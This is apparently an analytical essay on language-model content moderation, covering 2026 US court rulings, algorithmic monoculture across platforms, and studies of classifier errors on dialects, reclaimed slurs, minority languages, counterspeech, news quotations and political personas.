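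Judge Edward Davila drew a sharper line between moderation and personalisation in August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Meta, TikTok and Google wanted to stop California from enforcing a law that requires a parent's consent before a platform shows minors a personalised feed. They argued that moderation and personalisation are too intertwined to separate. Davila disagreed, reasoning that moderation applies rules that people wrote and has a "moral valence": a platform that bans hate speech conveys that hate speech is bad. Personalisation combines predictions, such as the chance that a user will like a post or finish a video, so a feed can fill up with cat videos even if nobody at the company has an opinion about cats. He therefore treated moderation as expressive and found that the companies hadn't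 shown that their personalised feeds were.

The order distinguishes platforms by who fills in the blank. A platform that bans nudity has filled it in itself, while one that shows each user whatever will probably interest them has left it to an algorithm. Barrett's example falls between these, because the owners have chosen the word "hateful" but it is so vague that the model mostly decides what counts. Neither judge had to decide a case like that.

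The California ruling is on appeal. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that the ruling protects platforms when they block speech but not when they recommend it. MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026) reports on a brief by the dean of Berkeley's law school and other professors, who argue that the First Amendment also protects judgments about which messages belong together. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, describes another brief, in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two allied groups stress young users' own rights.

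State courts have mostly dealt with recommendation too. Zhao, in *TikTok After Moody*, counts at least ten attorneys general who have defeated TikTok's motions to dismiss their lawsuits. Some judges relied on the question *Moody* left open, and others relied on different grounds, such as that the case concerned the app's design. At that stage a court assumes the complaint is accurate, so these rulings don't establish how TikTok's feed works. Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, whom Zhao cites, think the class of algorithms with no content standards at all is "probably close to nil".

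Zhao proposes asking whether a recommender uses features of the videos or only records of how people reacted to them. A risk classifier uses the content of the post, so it would count as expressive under that test. But Zhao also cites Stuart Benjamin, who suggested in 2013 that courts might one day exclude outputs that don't reflect human decisions. Such a rule could exclude a model told only to look for hate.

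Under the reasoning of both 2026 orders, a platform that gives its model a detailed hate speech policy has a much stronger claim to protection than one that gives it a single word. A detailed policy is also better for users, who can challenge it if they can see it. But the policy may not determine the model's verdict, as Li and colleagues found when they deleted rules from DynaGuard's policy. A court would need to see a similar test on the platform's own model to determine whose choice a removal was.

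### Five platforms and one base model

Editors disagree with one another, so a story that one newspaper turns down may run in another. Shared base models could remove that second chance. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. It is common in hiring, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites earlier work reporting that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same service to screen résumés.

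Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two competing firms that could use either their own independent methods or a more accurate algorithm available to both. They showed that sharing the algorithm can do harm even if nothing unexpected happens. They also describe a common worry that every employer may reject an applicant whom the shared algorithm rates poorly. Wisniak makes the same point about moderation in the interview with Hendrix. If Meta built its Llama models to treat pro-Palestinian posts as violent, any platform that used Llama without correcting this would repeat the mistake.

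Suppose authors send the same permitted posts to five platforms, and each platform wrongly blocks 5% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five block a given post is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. A newspaper that publishes 20 stories a day would then expect all five to block the same story once in about 440 years. If the errors are identical, it would expect all five to block one story a day.

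| Per million permitted posts | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked on at least one platform | 226,000 | 161,000 | 50,000 |
| Blocked on all five | 0.3 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong blocks, all platforms together | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |

In the middle column, a fault in the base model makes all five platforms block the same 2% of posts, and their other errors are independent. The shared fault alone keeps 20,000 posts off all five platforms.

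The total in the bottom row doesn't change. If the platforms have equal audiences, and the blocked posts are otherwise typical, authors together lose the same number of readers in each case. Monoculture concentrates the loss on fewer posts, which then can't appear on any of the platforms. This may not matter much for a restaurant review, but it matters a great deal for an eyewitness account of a police shooting, because one surviving copy is enough for other people to find and repeat.

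Real platforms are unlikely to be at either extreme. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether systems with common components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made failures more alike, generally more so for individuals than for groups. Sharing a base model gave mixed results that depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. Platforms also write different rules and set different thresholds, and even a change of random seed can alter a classifier's decision. The 2% in the example is a guess, and the argument's practical importance depends on the true figure.

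Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter also a co-author of the 2021 paper, reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about exclusion is mistaken, at least in hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without work whether employers use one algorithm or ninety. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, more people would get jobs with different algorithms than with a shared one. They set this case aside because it assumes that extra jobs appear.

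But removal works almost exactly like the case they set aside. A platform can leave up any number of posts, so a post that clears the threshold doesn't displace another, and the reply fails. The reply works better against complaints about demotion. A reader who stops after five posts sees five whatever the classifier does, so when one newspaper's story drops out, another's moves up. Monoculture then has more effect on which authors lose readers than on how many do.

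Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that errors may be easier to detect and correct when a single algorithm makes the decisions. A repair to a shared base model could help users on all five platforms at once, but first someone has to find the fault and the developer has to agree that it is one.

### The human rights standard

Wisniak's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, written for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, assesses automated moderation under international human rights law, which allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction has a basis in law, is necessary for a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. Platforms aren't states and may set stricter rules than the law does. But Wisniak argues, citing United Nations principles on business, that they have a responsibility to respect human rights, and that automated moderation often lacks the transparency needed to show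 that a restriction meets these conditions. This argument largely avoids the question of who is speaking, because on this view an unexplained removal is a problem whether a person or a model chose it.

The analysis draws on more than 200 academic papers and on interviews with staff at companies including Meta and Discord. In it, Wisniak cites one moderation system, built on a language model, that correctly passed 92.3% of permitted posts but caught only 43.1% of violations, and treats the low catch rate as the main failure. People whose posts are lawful have more reason to worry about the 7.7% of permitted posts that the system wrongly flagged. If 1% of all posts broke the rules, only about one in twenty flagged posts would be a violation.

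Several of the other concerns rest more on reasoning than on measurement. Wisniak argues that protests and crises are unusual by definition, so they are rare in training data and models will judge posts about them badly. That is plausible, but a base model's training data also includes a great deal about past protests, and the argument doesn't establish how often a model will misjudge posts about a new one. Wisniak told Hendrix that much of the work consisted of "trying to envision harms" and then asking engineers and others whether they could happen. This is a sensible way to list risks, but it can't show which are most common. Wisniak also says that many of the biases on the list affect automated moderation in general, not just language models.

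A more capable model doesn't help every lawful speaker. Some people write "unalive" for "suicide" to get past filters, and Wisniak cites research in which GPT-4o decoded up to 98.5% of such altered words when given context. Abusers use altered words, but so do activists who document human rights violations and expect a filter to misread their posts. If a platform can decode the words but still misjudges the post, these activists lose their workaround.

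Wisniak concludes that automatic removal by language models is still too risky and that the models are most promising for procedure, such as explaining decisions to users, speeding up appeals and finding systematic errors. Having people make every removal decision isn't realistic for a platform the size of Facebook. If such a platform gives up its language model, it will probably go back to an older classifier, and Wisniak accepts that older classifiers are worse at judging context. The number of news stories a language model wrongly flags therefore means little unless it is compared with what the older classifier, or a hurried reviewer, would have done with the same stories.

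## Tests on dialects, reclaimed words and minority languages

To test whether a classifier treats one group's speech worse than another's, researchers need correctly labeled texts, and the labelers should know the dialect or language. Someone who doesn't speak Tagalog can't tell a friendly Tagalog insult from a hostile one, and their labeling mistakes will later look like the classifier's. The researchers then run the texts through the classifier and count its false positives and misses (violations it lets through) for each group.

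Suppose speakers of two dialects review their own posts, and each group judges 500 of them harmless. A classifier then flags 10 of these posts in the first dialect and 30 in the second, so its false positive rates are 2% and 6%. The second dialect itself may have caused the higher rate, or people may have used it for rougher subjects. To rule out a difference in subject, some researchers write the same message in both dialects, but one version may be something no speaker of that dialect would write. Most tests of language models have one of these two weaknesses.

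### Three reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves, for instance to show pride or friendship. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how classifiers handle three of them, which they call the b-word, the f-word and the n-word. They used 300 English posts, 100 for each slur. About half came from Twitter, and most of the rest from a dataset of text that people wrote to make hate speech classifiers fail.

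The labels came from an earlier project, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026). They recruited 21 annotators through networks for women, Black and queer people in AI research, and at least five members of the relevant community judged each post. The annotators had to assume that the post's author belonged to the community, then say whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Chance and Chang counted the first two answers as "reclaimed" and the third as "derogatory", and used the majority answer. About 59% of the posts were labelled "reclaimed".

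The study tested four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard) and four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model called WildChat), with Perspective as a baseline. The general models were all at least about two years old by then, so newer ones may do better.

Agreement between the systems and the annotators was poor. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. As a group, the moderation systems did no better than the general models, and Perspective was near the bottom.

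The results also differed by slur. The table combines them with figures from the earlier project, which measured annotator agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on a similar scale to kappa.

| | B-word | F-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' agreement on whether the use is reclaimed (alpha) | 0.21 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Systems' agreement with the majority answer (kappa) | Highest | Low, and negative for some | Negative for nearly all |
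| Gap between Perspective's score and annotators' wish to report, author in the community | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| The same gap, author outside the community | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. The first row weakens that conclusion considerably. On the n-word, the annotators agreed no more than they would have by chance, so a different handful of people might well have given a different majority answer. No classifier, however capable, could reliably predict such an answer. The systems also did best on the slur the annotators agreed about most. Chance and Chang acknowledge the disagreement and say it tempers any claim that the systems fail at something people find easy.

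The last two rows are better evidence of a problem because they don't depend on a majority vote. Chance and colleagues asked the annotators whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech, first if a member of the community had written it and then if an outsider had. They compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for an attack on someone's identity. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to the share who wanted outsiders' posts reported and far from the share who wanted Black authors' posts reported. No post with the word scored below 0.40.

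### When "unsafe" has to mean "derogatory"

Chance and Chang could ask the general models directly whether a slur was reclaimed. They couldn't do this with Llama Guard 3, which labels text "safe" or "unsafe" with a hazard category, or with WildGuard, which classifies whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. They therefore counted "unsafe" or "harmful" as "derogatory", and did the same with any ShieldGemma score above 0.5.

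These labels don't mean the same thing. A post can use a slur affectionately and also threaten somebody, in which case "unsafe" is correct but counts as an error. A remark may also be derogatory without breaking any rule. The human labels have a similar flaw, because "neither" doesn't always mean "derogatory". Some annotators noticed that the f-word sometimes meant a cigarette and the b-word a dog. If most of them answered "neither" for such a post, a system that sensibly found nothing hateful in it would be marked wrong.

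The results are therefore useful as a record of what each system flags, but a poor guide to which one best recognises reclaimed language. The record matters because a platform acts on a flag whatever it was meant to measure. WildGuard's developers never intended it for social media posts, and a platform that used it to moderate them would have flagged all the posts with reclaimed words. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word at high rates, mostly as hate, although its hate category covers only text that demeans or dehumanises people.

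### Adding definitions to the prompt

In a further run, Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation agreed more with the annotators, while Llama 3.1 and WildChat got worse. The new prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community, an assumption the annotators had made from the start but the first prompt had left out. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this information about the author, which a platform's classifier often lacks.

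ShieldGemma takes a written policy as input, so the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system flags most of what it should and most of its flags are correct.) But the statement also lowered the average risk score of derogatory posts, by 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For posts with the n-word, the two drops were nearly equal, at 0.13 and 0.15. A platform could have had much the same effect on those posts by keeping the original policy and raising its threshold from 0.5 to about 0.64.

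Adding the definitions to the prompt changed the models' written reasons more than their decisions. "Reclamatory" became the most characteristic word in their explanations for calling a use of the n-word derogatory. The models repeated the policy's vocabulary whichever way they decided. A user who received such an explanation might believe that the platform had considered reclamation carefully.

### African American English since 2019

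The best-known early result on dialect comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap and colleagues, 2019). According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), it found that surface features of African American English were more strongly correlated with hate speech than features of what Sap and colleagues called White-aligned English. A classifier trained on data with this correlation can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

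At least one widely used older classifier still behaves this way. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert's average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for texts in African American English as for texts in standard American English, and its average identity-hate score was 8.8 times as high. These ratios don't show how many posts a platform would flag, because a ratio of 1.8 could be an increase from only 0.01 to 0.018.

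General language models show the same tendency. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, classify short messages in both dialects as toxic or not. On average, the models labeled messages in African American English toxic 9.1 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 showed a difference in that direction. But the toxicity test used only 20 pairs of messages, all confrontational or frustrated in tone. Törnberg made the dialect versions by applying a list of nine grammatical features, and did not give the models any platform's rules to apply.

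The gap was far larger when the models judged whether a text had a professional tone. It averaged 77 points and went against African American English in all 19 models. If a platform demotes posts for low quality, a model asked to find such posts could penalise the dialect much more heavily than one asked to find abuse.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) report both kinds of error on a larger set of texts. They tested filters that screen requests to image generators, using 2,400 harmless requests and 2,216 harmful ones in standard American English and five other varieties. The table shows two of the filters: NSFW-T, a small supervised classifier of the older type, and OpenAI's moderation service.

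| | Harmless, flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful, missed by NSFW-T | Harmless, flagged by OpenAI | Harmful, missed by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 11.9% | 0.1% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 71.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 25.9% | 0.3% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% | 0.2% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% | 74.6% |

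NSFW-T wrongly flagged twice as many harmless requests in African American English as in standard English, and nearly three times as many in Chicano English. It flagged fewer harmless requests in Jamaican English than in standard English. OpenAI's service flagged only about five of the 2,400 harmless requests in standard English and hardly more in any other variety. It missed most of the harmful requests in every variety, and somewhat more in African American and Jamaican English. Replacing NSFW-T with OpenAI's service would spare speakers of these varieties almost all wrong flags, but would let through much more abuse, including abuse aimed at them.

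No native speaker wrote or checked the dialect versions. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate the requests, then had another model translate them back to check that the meaning hadn't changed. Back-translation can't show whether the dialect was exaggerated, and exaggerated dialect may be flagged more often than real speech.

Classifiers can also wrongly flag minority speakers just for naming their own group in standard English. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that they often treated words for groups, such as "black", as evidence of hate. On one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half the texts were harmless. All five services also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, which challenges hate and often has to quote it.

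### Languages with few tests of their own

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most careful recent test outside English. It contains 13,579 short statements in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Three native speakers of each language judged its statements, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. They also used a companion test in four languages of Singapore, including Tamil. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after fine-tuning on labelled social media posts.

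| | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 89 | 83 | 80 | 88 | 86 |
| Gemma | 80 | 77 | 77 | 83 | 78 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 82 | 80 | 82 | 89 | 81 |
| Llama 8B | 65 | 59 | 69 | 72 | 59 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 71 | 68 | 76 | 80 | 65 |

Scores depended more on the model than on the language. In Tagalog, o3 scored 23 points higher than Llama 8B, while o3's own scores varied by only 9 points across the five languages. Small open models are cheap enough to run on every post, so a platform may well choose one, and its errors would fall heavily on speakers of Tagalog and Tamil.

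An F1 score doesn't separate false positives from misses, but Ng and colleagues also sorted their statements by type. The models often flagged counter-speech as hate because it repeats hateful words to condemn them. They made similar mistakes with negation, where a sentence denies something hateful, and also struggled with slang and implied hate. Speakers of one language can therefore have harmless posts removed while hateful ones stay up.

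Some guard models err mostly by failing to flag harmful prompts. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on a rival model, reports that Llama Guard 3 caught only 29% of the unsafe prompts in a multilingual collection of toxic prompts, though 95% of its flags were right. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested ShieldGemma on prompts about misinformation in eight languages. The model flagged 6% of the English prompts, 2% of the Nepali ones and none of the Igbo ones.

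A model that flags nothing in Igbo won't silence anyone who writes in it, but it will also miss abuse. If the platform notices, it may lower its flagging threshold for Igbo or add a list of forbidden words. Either change could cause too many Igbo posts to be flagged, and a test of the model alone wouldn't show this.

Most tests of guard models described as multilingual cover large languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses a test with about 29,000 examples in 17 languages, including German, Japanese and Swedish. The test in *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 language settings, including Canadian French. Neither test includes Igbo, Kurdish or Tamil, and both consist of exchanges with chatbots rather than social media posts.

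Developers made many of these tests by machine-translating English examples. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes good multilingual tests as scarce and uses machine translation to fill the gap. Translated examples can show whether a model recognises an English idea of harm in Polish. But they are unlikely to contain insults, jokes or political references that exist only in Polish, which are where a foreign classifier is most likely to go wrong. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues had their examples written directly in each language, although by language models.

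### Where the errors come from

Scarce training text is the most obvious cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues, which found that African American English made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Classifiers that filter for quality and toxicity removed a disproportionate share of this text, so the base model was trained on little of the dialect.

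Preference tuning, the next stage of training, can add to the problem. It uses reward models to score a language model's answers. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that these models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American English than on white mainstream English. The models also often gave higher scores to text in white mainstream English.

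Kim and colleagues tested the effect of scarce dialect examples directly by training a small classifier several times on the same number of examples and varying only the share in standard American English. When all the examples were in standard English, the false positive rate for the other varieties differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. The gap fell to 5.2 points when 0.5% of the examples were in other varieties, and to 0.1 when 1% were. The test was easy, since a classifier trained on balanced data made almost no mistakes and the same model had translated the training and test examples. Real dialect would surely need more examples. Still, the experiment is good evidence that missing examples can cause false positives.

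Tokenisation, the way a model cuts text into pieces, may cause other errors. A common English word is usually one token. A word in a language that was rare when the developer built the tokeniser may break into five or six fragments, each carrying little of the word's meaning. Kim and colleagues tested something similar, though not tokenisation itself, by adding random typing errors to standard English, enough to move the text about as far from the original as a dialect would. The typos made the filter NSFW-T miss more harmful requests but hardly changed its false positive rate. Broken-up words may therefore explain some misses, but not why the filter penalises Chicano English. Another filter, LatentGuard, flagged more harmless requests when they contained typos, so the effect probably varies by model.

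Some systems avoid the problem by translating posts into English before classifying them. The classifier can then work in the language it handles best, but any meaning lost in translation is unavailable to it. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) gives the example of "¡Qué mierda de gente!", roughly "What shitty people!", which was translated as "What bad people!" and sounded mild enough to pass. The opposite error would make a harmless expression offensive, and the person who posted it, who never sees the translation, would not know why it was flagged.

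People who speak two languages often mix them in one sentence, which linguists call code-switching. If a platform sends each post to a classifier for one language, part of a mixed post will be in a language that classifier wasn't built for. A multilingual model avoids the need to choose a language, but its training data may include few mixed sentences. Ng and colleagues write that code-switching is common online in Southeast Asia and that people often use it to evade moderation. They kept their main test statements mostly monolingual and left mixed ones for future work, so their scores may overstate how well classifiers handle the way many people there write.

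When annotators from outside a community read a friendly insult as abuse, they teach the classifier the same mistake, and having them label more text won't fix it. Hiring insiders helps, but the disagreement over reclaimed slurs suggests that it won't always produce a single right answer. Some developers have begun to use language models as annotators instead. For *BabelSafe*, five large models labelled each example, and Zhao and colleagues kept the examples on which at least four agreed. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time. A guard model could therefore score perfectly on such a test and still disagree with native speakers in almost one case in five.

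### Whether language models are an improvement

Even a mediocre large language model may help a lot in a language that never had its own classifier. For many languages, nobody has collected the labelled posts that a supervised classifier needs. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech data in 15 African languages, suggests that prompting a language model may detect hate speech better than fine-tuning an older model when there are few examples of hate speech, as in Yorùbá. OpenAI's o3 scored at least 80 in all eight languages that Ng and colleagues tested, without special training for the task.

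There is some evidence from English too. Perspective, the older service, did worse than most of the language models on reclaimed slurs. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged far fewer dialect requests than NSFW-T, but it also missed far more harmful requests, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

Where labelled posts do exist, small models can do well. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) reports that a small multilingual model averaged 64.5 on the *AfriHate* data after fine-tuning. Further training on social media text in African languages raised the average to 68.9 and the Yorùbá score from 53 to 78. Google's Gemma 1.1, a general model with seven billion parameters, averaged 24.3 when researchers only prompted it. That model is now old and weak, so the comparison shows how valuable local data is rather than how well a current model would do.

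Singapore government agencies already use a small classifier for English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil, described in *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025). An OpenAI model produces numerical summaries of each text. These carry general information about the languages, and the classifier learns the categories from local examples judged by local people. It did better than several commercial and open systems across 17 tests.

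Ng and colleagues' results also support using local data. After fine-tuning, Gemma did slightly better than o3 in Thai and Vietnamese, and precision, the share of flags that are right, rose across the models. But fine-tuning cut Gemma's score in Mandarin from 77 to 65, perhaps because the training posts lacked the disguised spellings that the test included. The Tagalog training posts were tweets about a Philippine election, and nearly half of them carried a hate label. A model trained on them might learn to associate election arguments with hate, and the test wouldn't reveal this because it is about insults to protected groups.

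### From a test score to a lost reader

A false positive rate depends on the texts as well as the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless texts in a set of long comments and 42.3% in a set of short posts. These figures don't show how many harmless posts it would flag on a particular platform. Half of the texts in these sets were hateful, far more than in a real feed, so a much smaller share of its flags would be correct on a platform.

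Thresholds make the gap in false positives between dialects hard to predict. NSFW-T scored harmless requests in African American English 0.14 higher on average than the same requests in standard English, which doubled the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5. We can't use that average to predict the gap on a platform that acts only above 0.95. The platform might flag almost no harmless posts in either dialect, or it might flag a few dozen that are nearly all in one of them. Platforms can also set a different threshold for each language, and outsiders who don't know those thresholds can't test them.

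A live system may have better information than the test provides. Chance and colleagues' annotators saw only the text of each post, and whether they wanted to report it often depended on who they imagined had written it. A platform also has access to the author's profile, the person they are replying to and the history of jokes between them. These signals might help it avoid wrongly flagging many reclaimed slurs, but they might also lead it to guess users' race or sexuality, which some users would find worse than an occasional wrongly flagged post.

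A test score also can't measure how many readers a wrongly flagged post loses. The reclaimed-word posts that WildGuard flagged could lose all their readers or none, depending on whether the platform removed them or only queued them for review.

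## Tests on news and political speech

News reports about abuse often repeat the abusive words. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who shouts a threat at a councillor uses the words, while a newspaper that quotes the threat only mentions them. A classifier that can't tell use from mention will treat the newspaper's report like the threat itself.

### One headline under several rules

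Suppose the newspaper's headline is "'We know where you live,' speaker tells councillor at housing protest". This headline doesn't break Llama Guard's rule on violent crimes, or the similar rule in *GLiGuard* (2026), because quoting a threat doesn't promote violence. But *CourtGuard* quotes a rule that forbids chatbots from generating "threats or encouragement of physical harm", and a literal reader could say the headline contains a threat.

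UNESCO's definition of hate speech is no clearer than Llama Guard's about whether a news story that quotes a slur counts as hate speech. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* quotes UNESCO's definition as covering anything that "uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of their identity.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, use simple arithmetic to distinguish these readings. GPT-4.1 scores a text from 0 to 10 on each of six features, without being told which rule will apply, and fixed formulas turn the scores into a verdict under each of three rules. The scores below are invented, but the verdicts follow from the published formulas.

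| | The speaker's own post | The newspaper's report |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh wording | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful theme | 7 | 7 |
| Approval or encouragement | 8 | 1 |
| Neutral or critical distance | 0 | 8 |
| Steps or methods | 1 | 1 |
| Detail that is easy to imitate | 1 | 1 |
| Verdict on wording | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Verdict on intention | Unsafe | Safe |
| Verdict on practical help | Safe | Safe |

A text breaks the wording rule if it scores above 2 for harsh wording. It breaks the intention rule if its theme and approval scores are both above 3 and its approval score is more than 2 points higher than its distance score. Approval minus distance is 8 for the speaker's post and −7 for the report. A text breaks the rule on practical help if it scores above 3 for theme and above 4 for either steps or detail.

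The written version of the wording rule exempts quoted language unless it is severe, repeated or dominant. But the formula omits the distance score, so the exemption works only if GPT-4.1 has already scored the quoted words low.

### How often models mistake mention for use

Zhang, Peng and Loftin gave the written rules to four language models and compared the models' classifications with the formulas' labels. Under the wording rule, the models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language that the rule exempts. On 20,000 online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of violations of that rule but matched only 63% of the labels, so it must have flagged many permitted comments.

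GPT-5.2 caught only 33% of the violations under the intention rule, though it agreed with 91% of the labels because few comments broke the rule. A platform that switched to an intention rule to protect journalists might therefore let through many veiled threats. But the result depends on the posts. The same model caught 90% of the violations in a dataset from OpenAI.

Classifiers can also mistake counterspeech for the hate or misinformation it challenges. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave classifiers pairs of texts, each with a hateful or false statement and a reply that challenged it. GPT-4 wrongly labelled 8.9% (plus or minus about five percentage points) of the replies to hateful statements as hateful, and 10.2% of the replies to false claims as misinformation. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged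 20% of the replies to hate.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly whether each reply used the harmful words or mentioned them. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it answered this question incorrectly, and 4.5% of those where it answered correctly. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. These models are old now. Newspaper articles should also be easier to classify than social media replies, since journalists normally use quotation marks and name the speaker, while a witness who posts "he said he'd burn the place down" may do neither.

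Whether a classifier flags a post also depends on the category it looks for. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), counterspeech averaged about 0.75 for offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, but less than 0.1 for toxicity. According to the paper, the offensiveness classifier probably reacts to the hateful claim that the writer has to restate. A platform that demoted posts for offensiveness could penalise counterspeech that a toxicity rule would leave alone.

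### Violent subjects and named groups

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues through OpenAI's moderation service. Wikipedia covers many of the same events as the news, in a neutral tone. The service flagged 2.4% of the pages, or about 75, and 81.5% of its flags were for violence.

One of those pages described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Another covered human rights abuses in Turkmenistan, and several were about television police dramas. OpenAI says the service isn't meant to catch neutral descriptions of violence in context. By that standard, most of these flags look like mistakes, though some might be useful to a platform that wanted to put a warning screen over upsetting material.

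A classifier can also flag a story because of the people in it. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on seven datasets. They measured "speech suppression" for nine identity groups by dividing the false positive rate for texts about a group by the rate for the whole dataset. If a service wrongly flags 3% of permitted texts about disabled people and 2% of all permitted texts, the result is 1.5. A result above 1 means that the service wrongly flags texts about the group more often than average.

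Texts about seven of the nine groups, including men and white people, fared worse than average overall. The exceptions were texts about straight people and Christians. So part of the problem seems to be that the services react to any mention of identity, whether or not the group is a minority. Their stated reasons for flagging texts followed stereotypes, with self-harm given for texts about disability and hate for texts about non-Christian religions. A newspaper's report on disability benefits or an attack on a mosque could plausibly be flagged for the same reasons, though the datasets consisted of online comments, film and television summaries and similar material.

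The ratio understates the gap for a group that makes up much of the dataset, because the group's own texts raise the average that the group is compared with. It also leaves out abuse that a service misses. Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's service wrongly flagged a very large share of the harmless texts about disabled people in one dataset, but that most of the services tested often missed hate speech against disabled people.

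### What a political persona changes

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tests how much adopting a political outlook can alter a language model's moderation. The researchers had six open models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 personas, which were short descriptions of imaginary people. The questionnaire places a person on two scales, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers picked 400 personas with extreme positions and had the model look for hate speech as each of them.

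Giving Llama 3.1 70B a persona hardly changed its overall accuracy on 10,000 statements, which was 78.0% without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. But its right-wing authoritarian personas flagged 31.5% of the statements and its left-wing libertarian ones flagged 36.7%, a difference of 520 flags. Based on the published precision and recall, about 210 of the extra flags were correct and 310 were wrong, so the left-wing libertarian personas were only one percentage point less accurate.

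The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Human annotators had labelled all of them as hateful. The table shows the share that left-wing and right-wing personas flagged.

| Target of the post | Llama 8B, left | Llama 8B, right | Llama 70B, left | Llama 70B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 42% | 61% | 41% |
| Republicans | 51% | 41% | 56% | 68% |
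| Conservatives | 56% | 42% | 54% | 62% |

Left-wing personas were stricter about every target in the smaller model, while in the larger one, personas on each side were stricter about attacks on their own side. Qwen2.5 32B, another fairly large model, also showed this second pattern. More capable models may simply be better at playing a partisan, but three text models are too few to establish that.

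All 688 posts in this part of the study counted as hateful, so the only possible error was failing to flag one. The results show which side's abuse a partisan model would leave up, but not how often it would flag fair criticism or where the models lean without a persona. A platform has no obvious reason to tell its moderation model to be an extremist, but a milder partisan persona could arise by accident, for example if staff asked a model to judge posts "as a typical user of this forum" and the forum had a strong political slant.

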